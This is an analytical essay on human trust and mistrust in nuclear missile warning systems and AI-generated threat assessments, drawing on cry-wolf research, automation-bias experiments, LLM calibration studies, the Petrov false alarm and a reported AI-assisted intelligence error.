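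A duty officer's first response is to check the other sensors. Checking takes so little effort compared with the harm of missing an attack that the officer should check every alarm, however unreliable the system. This reasoning doesn't help a president in the same way, because a president could respond by launching nuclear weapons, and launching on a false alarm would be catastrophic, as would missing a real attack. An officer who responded to alarms as often as they had proved true, as most of Bliss's students did, would never respond to a report of an attack, because no such report has been true.

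The cry-wolf effect is weaker when people can check an alarm for themselves. In later laboratory experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were true, but they ignored far fewer once they could check whether an alarm was valid, even when checking took effort. The load from other tasks also made a difference. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that urgent-sounding spoken alarms also reduced the effect.

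### False alarms outside the laboratory

Designers often set alarms to go off easily because they assume a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007). For example, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of residents in the Southeast, reports that about 75 percent of US tornado warnings are false alarms. From 1986 to 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of the warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. The comparison allowed for other differences between areas, but places with poor warnings may also have been more dangerous in ways nobody measured.

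The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to prepare, and that openness from the agency can help preserve trust.

Members of the public have little training and no access to the sensors, so professionals are a better comparison for warning crews. In 2009 the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict developing on their own screens.

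Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee did much worse. In July 2012 three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The alarms worked as designed, but the guards failed to properly assess what had set them off, at a site where false alarms were common and intruders almost unknown.

The difference between the two cases fits the laboratory results. Controllers regularly saw real conflicts and could easily see the evidence behind each alert, while the guards had hardly ever seen a real intruder. Missile warning crews resemble the controllers in their training and access to sensor data, but like the guards they seldom face a real attack, and they have never faced a nuclear one.

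A false alarm can also leave people more afraid. In January 2018 the state of Hawaii mistakenly sent residents a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Researchers analysed more than a million tweets from people who probably lived there, and UCI News reported that many remained anxious after the alert turned out to be false. Breznitz's participants became less afraid after a cancelled shock, but a laboratory shock is a much smaller threat than a missile. A leader who had lived through a terrifying false alarm might therefore react more strongly to the next one, and the cry-wolf experiments give little guidance about that.

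### Looking for something that is almost never there

People also miss rare targets when there are no alarms to tire of. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Volunteers who seldom found anything gave up the search sooner.

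One percent is still far more often than a warning officer could expect to see an attack. On the example prior of 1 in 100,000 a day, an officer could work a whole career without one. It would be wrong to extend Wolfe's numbers to such rare events, because nobody has tested events that rare and the job is different. Software flags the event for warning officers, so they don't have to spot a missile in a cluttered picture. The effect is more likely to appear when they then decide what the event means and how long to keep looking for other explanations.

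This apparent bias is partly good reasoning, since people are right to disbelieve most alarms on an ordinary day. The danger is that they will keep doing so in a crisis.

### Learning to stop checking

The second prediction comes from research on automation bias, which can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't raise an alarm (an error of omission) or to follow the machine's wrong advice (an error of commission). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a 1999 flight simulator study, which Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than participants with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't point out, and they followed its advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

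Steady performance seems to make people worse at noticing a failure. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had participants fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed the same throughout, and about 82 percent when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the same pattern more widely, with people making more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

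The worrying case for a warning system is a first failure after years of working correctly. Laboratory participants encountered several failures in an hour, so they had some reason to stay alert. A warning crew might work for years with software that sorts launches correctly. If the software then classified the first missile of an attack as a test, no alarm would prompt anyone to check.

In the opening weeks of the 2003 Iraq War, US Army crews trusted their Patriot air defence system too much and shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three people. The system's software had misidentified both aircraft as enemy missiles. Soldiers had the final say over whether to fire, but they believed the automated radar. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot community, which had a culture of "trusting the system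 without question".

Participants in the laboratory experiments learn to trust the machine by watching it work in a simulator. Patriot crews had seen few real missile attacks, and much of their trust came instead from the organisation that trained them. People can therefore trust a warning system too much without having any experience of it.

Fifteen years earlier, in 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The crew already believed that they were under attack, so distrusting the machine made them more dangerous, whereas Petrov's doubts about the Soviet satellites made him more cautious.

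### After people see a machine fail

People who trust a machine too much because they have never seen it fail may trust it too little after a single failure. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. They asked participants to choose between a forecasting algorithm and a human forecaster, and those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes tended to choose the human, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better overall. Horowitz and colleagues point out that, after seeing mistakes, participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person.

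Some evidence suggests similar distrust among military personnel. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed the people who direct air strikes in support of troops on the ground and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. Respondents reasoned that a pilot at risk would try harder, although there was no evidence that pilots on board performed better. Other military personnel dispute the finding and argue that troops are learning to trust drones.

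Horowitz describes over-trust and distrust as stages in the life of a technology. Early enthusiasm leads people to trust it too much, accidents and disappointments then lead them to trust it too little, and experience finally matches their trust to its performance. This seems plausible for launch-detection software, but nobody can gain the experience needed for the last stage with software that judges whether an attack is under way. Users could stay in either of the first two stages indefinitely, or a single false alarm could move them from one to the other.

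### A simulated nuclear crisis

For an undergraduate thesis, Tao Burga tested both effects in a setting close to nuclear warning. The experiment's 113 participants had to decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea.

Each participant went through five imaginary crises, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. In every crisis they saw 25 warning indicators. An indicator might show nothing abnormal, or that North Korean communications had suddenly gone almost silent, possibly because commanders had moved to secret channels before an attack. Participants estimated the percent chance that North Korea would launch, then decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

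Burga divided the participants into three groups. One saw only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Burga had written them for the experiment. For one of these groups, the AI's assessments roughly agreed with the outcomes of all four practice crises. For the other, the AI made one mistake, a clearly unreasonable warning about a low-risk crisis.

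In the fifth crisis, the indicators pointed to little danger, but the AI put the probability of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike. The table shows how many participants launched a strike. The counts are the whole numbers that fit the percentages in the thesis summary and add up to 113.

| Group | Launched a strike | Percentage |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
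| AI that had been right four times | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once in practice | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

Participants with the reliable AI launched more than three times as often as those without one. They also raised their own estimates of the danger, so they seem to have believed the AI rather than just obeyed it. Participants who had seen the AI fail behaved almost exactly like those with no AI.

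The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the strike rate is about 19 to 48 percent in the group with AI (11 strikes among 35 people) and about 3 to 23 percent in the group without it.

It is also debatable whether the people who followed the AI were unreasonable. They had seen it get four crises right, but a system that was wrong half the time would still do that about 6 percent of the time, so this was weak evidence for starting a nuclear war. Participants also believed that the AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators they could see, so those who followed it would have had to assume that it had noticed a pattern they had missed. With 25 indicators and less than two minutes, some may have thought so.

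Burga's participants had seen four crises and learned the true outcome of each, so they could compare the AI's judgment of whether an attack was coming with what happened. No warning officer has such a record. The experiment therefore tested what people do after a short record of success at the task itself. An officer would have to extend trust from detecting launches to judging whether an attack is coming. People might be more careful about that, or they might not notice the difference, and Burga's results don't show which.

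The apparent benefit of seeing a failure is also hard to interpret, because the AI was wrong in the fifth crisis and anyone who ignored it made the right choice. If the AI had been the first to detect a real attack, the same distrust would have been a mistake. Burga treats staged failures as a promising part of training, but the main comparison doesn't show whether participants got better at telling good advice from bad or just stopped listening, as Dietvorst's participants seem to have done.

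Burga lists other limits, including a sample in which 68 percent had no relevant expertise and only 9 percent had a military connection. The study tested only one crisis, and answering a survey is very different from making a real decision about nuclear weapons. The stress and complexity of a real crisis could make people lean on the AI more, but real leaders might also think harder and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. North Korea had also not fired anything when participants decided whether to strike, whereas a warning officer has to judge whether missiles are already on the way and has sensors that can confirm or contradict the alarm.

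The study also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert. Participants might have followed a confident general just as readily, in which case the effect would have little to do with automation.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Two larger experiments included a human adviser. The first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. A human analyst or an AI then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

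Horowitz and Kahn compared how often people with different backgrounds in AI switched their answers after advice from an AI. They measured background by knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know its limits.

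The differences are fairly small, and switching wasn't always a mistake, because the AI was sometimes right. In the practice rounds the average participant got only 2.65 of five aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so it made sense to consider advice from any source. The survey also measured experience with AI in general. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years has learned something about AI, but nothing about how a particular warning system would perform in an attack.

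In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials counted, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

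Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. These figures probably overstate how much people distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice were counted. Some "rejections" may therefore be trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people who kept their answers may simply have been confident in them.

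Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 percent after human advice, and the gap was small in the public group too. This adds to the doubt about Burga's result, since some of what researchers call automation bias may be a willingness to follow any adviser who seems competent.

Cadets did respond to a description of the adviser's testing. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is what one would want from an officer with no other information. But in the experiment the accuracy of the advice was random, so the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right.

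A warning officer could make the same mistake for a better reason. After thousands of launches, an engineer could truthfully call a system extensively tested, and the officer might assume that this includes the system's ability to judge an attack, which nobody has tested.

The cadets' lower error rate may not come from military training. They took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar, and they came from one country instead of nine. They also had better practice scores, though Kahn and colleagues adjusted for those. Cadets are also not yet officers, and there appears to be no public experiment of this kind with serving missile warning crews or with the senior officials who would join a conference about an attack.

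### Duty crews

Without experiments, the best evidence about crews comes from past alarms and from people who have worked with them. In *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley write that many people on watch don't believe a surprise attack could happen and treat exercises as an obligation. Nuño is a naval officer who had served in airborne nuclear command and control, and Standley had managed research on detecting nuclear explosions. The exercises also tend to follow a familiar plot, in which tension builds before anyone launches. Their account isn't based on a survey, and both wanted better training, but it agrees with what the cry-wolf and rare-target research would predict.

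Nuño and Standley compare these crews with the two soldiers operating a radar in Hawaii on the morning of 7 December 1941. The radar showed more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, the largest group one of the soldiers had ever seen. They checked the equipment for faults, found none and reported the aircraft to headquarters, where an officer said they were friendly bombers. They were in fact Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor. The radar had worked and the soldiers had done their job, but the officer had a harmless explanation ready and no experience of an attack.

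An enemy could try to encourage disbelief in warnings. Breznitz distinguished "naive" dangers, such as storms, from "cynical" ones, in which an opponent can exploit the victim's reactions. Nuño and Standley warn that an enemy could secretly cause false alarms until operators became reluctant to declare an emergency.

The record from 1980 is more reassuring. When the faulty chip caused a second alarm that June, officers again had bomber crews start their engines but didn't escalate the alarm as far as the first. They kept the easy precaution but were more sceptical that an attack was under way, which is close to how they should respond if they weigh the consequences of each kind of error. But they knew that NORAD was looking for the fault, so their response may be weak evidence of how they would have handled an unfamiliar alarm.

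Crews could also make both errors at once. They might stop looking for launches the system has missed (high reliance, in Meyer's terms) and doubt a true report of an attack (low compliance). Either error would make them slower to recognise a real attack.

An organisation can build the same distrust into its equipment. Nuño and Standley describe what insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome" in the system that detects nuclear explosions. To avoid false alarms, engineers may require several sensors to detect an explosion before the software reports it. If three independent sensors each detect 90 percent of explosions, at least one will detect 99.9 percent, but all three will detect only about 73 percent. Nuño and Standley put much of the blame on companies that both design the system and sell the sensors, because a stricter rule means the government has to buy more of them. As with SAC's stricter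 rule after June 1980, the peacetime record would not reveal the added risk of missing a real attack.

### Leaders

A president has almost no alarms to learn from, because no known American alarm has led to the missile attack conference that would include the president. Crews can grow tired of false alarms, but a president will probably hear the first one with no personal experience of the system.

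The cry-wolf research therefore hardly applies to leaders, and the research on over-trust applies only in part. Leaders haven't spent years watching the system work, as pilots have with an autopilot. Like the Patriot crews, they would get most of their trust from other people, through briefings and the knowledge that the system has been in service since before they took office. Burga's participants are the closest comparison, because they too had to decide about nuclear weapons with little time or expertise.

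Leaders should also trust an alarm more than crews do. By the time it reaches a president, several groups of officers have checked it and failed to explain it away, so it is much more likely to be real than a typical alarm at a radar site. How much more likely is hard to know, because it depends on how the officers checked it. Their agreement is strong evidence if they worked independently and looked at the raw data, but if they all read the same AI assessment and found no reason to object, they may only be repeating its judgment.

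Leaders can also trust a warning system too little. Dietvorst's results suggest that a president who had once received a false alarm, or seen another AI tool make an embarrassing mistake, might dismiss a sound assessment. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, when a false alarm is more likely than an attack, but harder to defend in a severe crisis. A leader who already expected an attack might also dismiss a correct report that there was none, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

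AI could make the crews' position more like that of leaders. In 1983, crews evaluated about five possible threats a week. If new software filtered out nine tenths of these, crews would evaluate about one every two weeks. Each remaining alarm would be more likely to be real, as long as the software didn't also filter out real threats, and crews would be right to take it more seriously. But they would have less practice at finding out what was wrong with an alarm, and fewer reminders that the system can fail.

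## Does a fluent, confident assessment supply the missing experience or hide its absence?

A language model can describe an incoming attack clearly and attach a probability, much as an experienced officer might on the conference call. Crews and leaders who have never seen an attack may be tempted to treat its assessment as the experienced judgment they lack. Whether they should depends on what experience adds to an expert's judgment and whether the model has had any.

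### What experience gives an expert

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed.

They treat skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. Chess masters have an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell which infants were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

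Recognition of this kind requires an environment with reliable cues and a chance for the expert to learn them through practice and feedback. The nurses had both, because infections have early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock traders lack reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

Launch detection meets both conditions. Engine plumes follow regular physics, and crews soon learn whether a missile landed where they predicted. An attack might also have reliable cues, such as the number of missiles and their targets, but nobody has been able to learn them from real cases, and an enemy would have reason to hide them.

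Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others "fractionated expertise", and think it is normal. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, which someone is trying to conceal. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among experienced intelligence analysts. This resembles the difference between finding a missile in sensor data and judging what a government intends.

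Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether their judgment is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring the confidence and asking whether the environment is predictable and whether the judge has had a chance to learn it.

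A language model has had no more feedback on real nuclear attacks than its users have. It has learned from far more text than any officer could read, probably including histories of false alarms, works of strategy and novels about nuclear war, but none of that text records what a nuclear attack looked like to a warning system or whether an assessment of one was right. Training on simulated attacks would teach it only what their designers believe an attack would look like.

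Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Similarly, if a false alarm in a crisis led one country to ready its bombers, the other might move its own forces in response, and software could then treat those movements as confirmation.

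But these conditions apply to intuition, and a model can also reason step by step from physics and known facts. The lack of feedback therefore doesn't prove that AI would misjudge an attack, but it does mean that the model's confidence is no reason to believe its assessment. The recipient has to look at the evidence and the argument.

### What AI can add without having seen an attack

Much of assessing an alarm is finding out what else could have caused it, and there is plenty of real experience to draw on for that. NORAD evaluated 999 possible threats between 1977 and 1983, more than any one officer could have handled or remembered. A model with access to the full logs could search them in seconds. When the Mount Hebo radar reported a missile in October 1979, for example, a model could have found in the logs that another radar had mistaken a falling object for a missile a few weeks earlier,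 and then checked which objects were due to fall out of orbit that morning.

AI could also bring together evidence that people have to collect from different screens. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms between 1979 and 1995. In three of them, the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Software could display that information next to the alarm immediately. Horowitz and colleagues expect that automation, properly used, could give leaders more time in a crisis.

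A model could also state the prior probability it used and show how the answer would change with a different one. In the worked example, the answer was 3 percent with one prior and 97 percent with another. An officer could do this calculation by hand, but probably not while answering the telephone and checking the radars.

Listing the possible explanations may improve the model's judgment too. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger language models were much better calibrated when a question came with several possible answers, including wrong ones, though smaller models still struggled. A large model might therefore give a more sensible probability if an officer asked it to choose between an attack, a stray test, a space launch, reflected sunlight and a computer fault, rather than just asking whether there was an attack. But the officer's list may omit the true cause of the alarm,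 whereas an ordinary multiple-choice question includes the right answer.

This gap greatly affects how much an officer should believe the alarm. Suppose the AI correctly rules out every innocent cause on its list for an ordinary-day alarm, and would never explain away a real attack. If the listed causes account for 95 percent of false alarms, only one false alarm in 20 would remain unexplained. The odds of an attack would then rise twentyfold, taking its probability from 3 percent to about 40 percent.

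| Share of false alarms with a cause on the list | Probability of attack if the AI rules out every listed cause |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 14% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 77% |

A long, well-written list can seem to cover nearly every cause, but its length doesn't show how much it actually covers. Engineers can estimate this by going through the record of past alarms in order and counting how often the cause was already known. The serious alarms are a reason for caution. For example, nobody had identified the faulty chip when it produced the alarm of 3 June 1980.

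AI can therefore supply a good deal of experience of false alarms, but it cannot supply experience of attacks. A reader may find it hard to tell which parts of an assessment rest on experience, because the model writes about false alarms and attacks in the same way.

### Why a well-written answer is convincing

Fluency, the ease with which a text is read and understood, can make the content seem truer. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

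Relying on fluency makes sense in everyday life, because people have often met true statements before, and familiar statements are easier to read. But people can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In experiments that Christian Unkelbach published in 2007, participants were more likely to judge easy-to-read statements false after training in which such statements tended to be false. They needed feedback to learn this, and warning officers get none on assessments of real attacks.

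These experiments used short statements and found modest effects, so they don't show that a fluent paragraph would persuade a general. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides closer evidence. In that study, 301 people recruited online each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects, and the rest were trivia.

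Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model computes for its answer, which users don't normally see. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Internal confidence was a useful indicator of the models' reliability, but the explanations didn't convey that information to the people reading them.

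In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants didn't know enough about the subjects to use the longer explanations to find mistakes.

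An officer has expert knowledge and sensor data that these participants lacked, so if the AI writes that a radar detected four objects, the officer can check the radar. But if it writes that the pattern of launches is typical of a first strike, the officer is in much the same position as the participants, because nobody knows from experience what is typical of one.

### Does it help if the model hedges?

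The same experiment tested explanations in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants trusted the hedged answers less, which is appropriate if the hedging is informative. When the researchers selected only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' trust was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

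This is encouraging, but Steyvers and colleagues found that the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Participants who knew that an answer was doubtful still didn't know the right one. In a warning centre, knowing that an assessment is doubtful would still be valuable, because officers could check other sensors or wait.

Hedging helps only if the model hedges in the right places. Steyvers and colleagues could check this because every question in their experiment had a known answer. If a model wrote "somewhat sure" about an attack, nobody could compare the phrase with past attacks to see whether it should have written "not sure". The experiment didn't test whether careful hedging makes an assessment more persuasive than a blunt one, but it might, because people expect an expert who knows the limits of the evidence to hedge.

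The models in this study date from 2022 to 2024. Newer models may write better explanations, which would help readers who can check them but might make other readers even more confident. Calabria (2026) makes the related argument in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that the sophistication that reduces an AI's routine errors also makes it better at misleading people.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

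Many assessments would include a confidence figure, since a language model can state how likely it is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested such figures from 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models reported 88 percent confidence in their answers and got 79 percent right. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law-school entrance test, and underconfident on easy ones.

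People show the same pattern. One explanation is that their confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder.

To study difficulty on its own, the researchers had each model guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. Each model also stated the chance that its guess would be within one, five, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provided the correct probability. For the hardest version, guessing within one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2 percent, while the true chance was 9.6 percent.

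The average combines very different results from two types of model. On the life-expectancy questions, models designed to reason before answering stated an average confidence of 53.5 percent, and the true figure was 54.2 percent. Ordinary chat models stated 66.5 percent on average, and the true figure was 52.8 percent. The oldest Claude model in the test stated almost 80 percent when the true figure was 53 percent. A language model's stated confidence is therefore not always inflated, and current models may do better than those tested, which all came out in 2024 or 2025.

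The good results still came from a subject with excellent records. Governments have counted millions of deaths by age and sex, and a model could have learned those frequencies from published tables. No such table exists for nuclear attacks. Michael and colleagues show that some models can turn known frequencies into sensible probabilities. That ability would help a model state how often a radar mistakes a falling rocket body for a missile, but it is not evidence that a probability of attack would be equally good.

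A precise number can look like a sign of experience. A weather forecaster's 70 percent chance of rain is based on thousands of earlier forecasts, and people may assume the same of a military system's figure. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, a contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 percent certainty four months in advance. This one success is weak evidence that the system works, because it would favour Rhombus by only 2 to 1 over a rival that had put the chance at 40 percent. To learn more, one would need all of the system's 80 percent forecasts, including any that turned out wrong.

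Rhombus also told Fortune that it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. Launches are frequent enough for customers to check the alerts, so a good record would be stronger evidence than a single famous success, but only evidence that Rhombus can predict launches.

### Petrov's screen

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is the best-known case of a machine reporting an attack at its highest level of confidence when it had measured only a flash of light. The system did not use AI in the modern sense.

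Forden explains how this happened. The designers had tried to prevent such errors by having the satellites look at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. The system had entered service only the year before, so this may have been the first such alignment since then. According to RFE/RL, a computer program that was supposed to filter out such reflections failed.

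In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks. If the checks were independent and each let through half of all false signals, only about one false signal in 537 million would pass all 29. But one bright reflection in the right place might satisfy many of the checks for the same reason, and then passing them all would prove little. Kahneman and Klein make the same point about redundant evidence, which in this case would be built into the machine.

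Petrov, who knew that the system had flaws, became suspicious partly because the alert was so strong. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, and that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Other operators told him they had registered no missiles, but the protocol required him to rely on the computer. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radars would have picked up missiles only minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was probably weak evidence when he decided.

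Petrov's main reason for rejecting the alarm was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He had no experience of nuclear war to support this. He relied on what his superiors had repeatedly told him, that the Americans would launch a massive strike. That theory gave the right answer, but it could have failed if the Americans had fired a few missiles first to destroy Soviet command centres. It could also have made a different false alarm more dangerous. Forden suggests that if the sunlight that triggered the alarm had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake.

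Petrov doubted the equipment because he knew how it worked, but his idea of what an attack would look like came from what he had been taught. The case shows that a machine can give its highest confidence rating to a claim without good evidence, and that someone who knows how the machine works may recognize the mistake. It doesn't show that officers usually will, and Petrov thought that colleagues with a purely military education would have passed the alarm on.

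The case also doesn't show that modern AI would have done worse. A language model given only the words "launch" and "highest reliability" would probably have written a persuasive warning, but software that also had the satellite's measurements and the position of the sun could have worked out that a reflection was likely. The outcome would depend on which data engineers connected to the model, and a reader might not be able to tell from the prose which data it had.

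### The Chinese ship

A more recent case did involve a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it.

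According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The system drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and it got the cargo wrong. For the write-up, the analyst had AI put the result into the usual format of an intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

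The chatbot's first mistake is the less surprising one, since analysts can misread a manifest on their own. The second step, putting the findings into the standard format, bears more directly on trust. It added no evidence about the cargo, but it produced what Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They had presumably learned to trust such documents from earlier reports that people had researched and written. Because the format was the same, that trust extended to a conclusion reached in a different way.

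Much about the incident remains uncertain. CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but that the material they released didn't independently establish what went wrong. The senators wrote of a "potential" AI hallucination.

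If CNN's account is right, a false AI-assisted report can pass through several levels of a military organisation and come close to causing a confrontation between nuclear powers. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that this happened under direct human supervision. A person asked the question, read the answer and sent the report, and other people prepared to act on it. This supervision didn't help until someone examined what the conclusion was based on.

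The incident is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct or how often analysts err without AI. Analysts also made mistakes before they had chatbots, as when American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Missile warning also differs from this case in the checks available and the time to use them. Warning officers have satellites and radars that observe missiles directly, and their procedures already include checking the raw data. The ship report seems to have had no comparable step, and according to Schuler, CNN found no single military standard for verifying information from AI. But a ship takes days to cross an ocean, and a missile takes at most about half an hour to arrive. Officials found the mistake when the operation was about to begin, and a similar delay in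 missile warning could use up all the time a president has to decide.

### A test for an assessment

A reader who can't compare an attack assessment with past attacks can still find out whether it responds to evidence. Even without a real attack, engineers can give the model the same alarm twice, with one fact changed, and compare the answers.

The table starts from the worked example's alarm in a severe crisis, where the chance of an attack given the alarm is 97 percent. It shows how a sound assessment should respond to each change. The radar is assumed to detect nine in ten real attacks by that point and to stay quiet in 99 percent of false alarms.

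| Change | Probability of attack |
|---|---:|
| None | 97% |
| The prior is that of an ordinary day | 3% |
| A working radar with a clear view detects nothing | 77% |
| A second copy of the same satellite report arrives | 97% |
| Someone rewrites the assessment in an official format | 97% |

A model that reports about 97 percent in every row is not using the evidence, however good its explanation sounds. A model whose confidence rises in either of the last two rows is counting the same evidence twice or responding to style. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, so a model could pass by changing its estimate in the right direction but by too much or too little, and nobody knows the right amount for evidence about intent.

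The reader also needs to know which parts of the assessment rest on real cases. A useful assessment might make clear that the satellites detected a heat source, that sensors of this type have detected thousands of launches, that nobody has yet ruled out reflected sunlight, and that no past attack supports the estimate of intent. The model shouldn't be the only source for this information, because it can describe its own sources fluently and still get them wrong. Engineers can take the counts of past cases directly from the logs.

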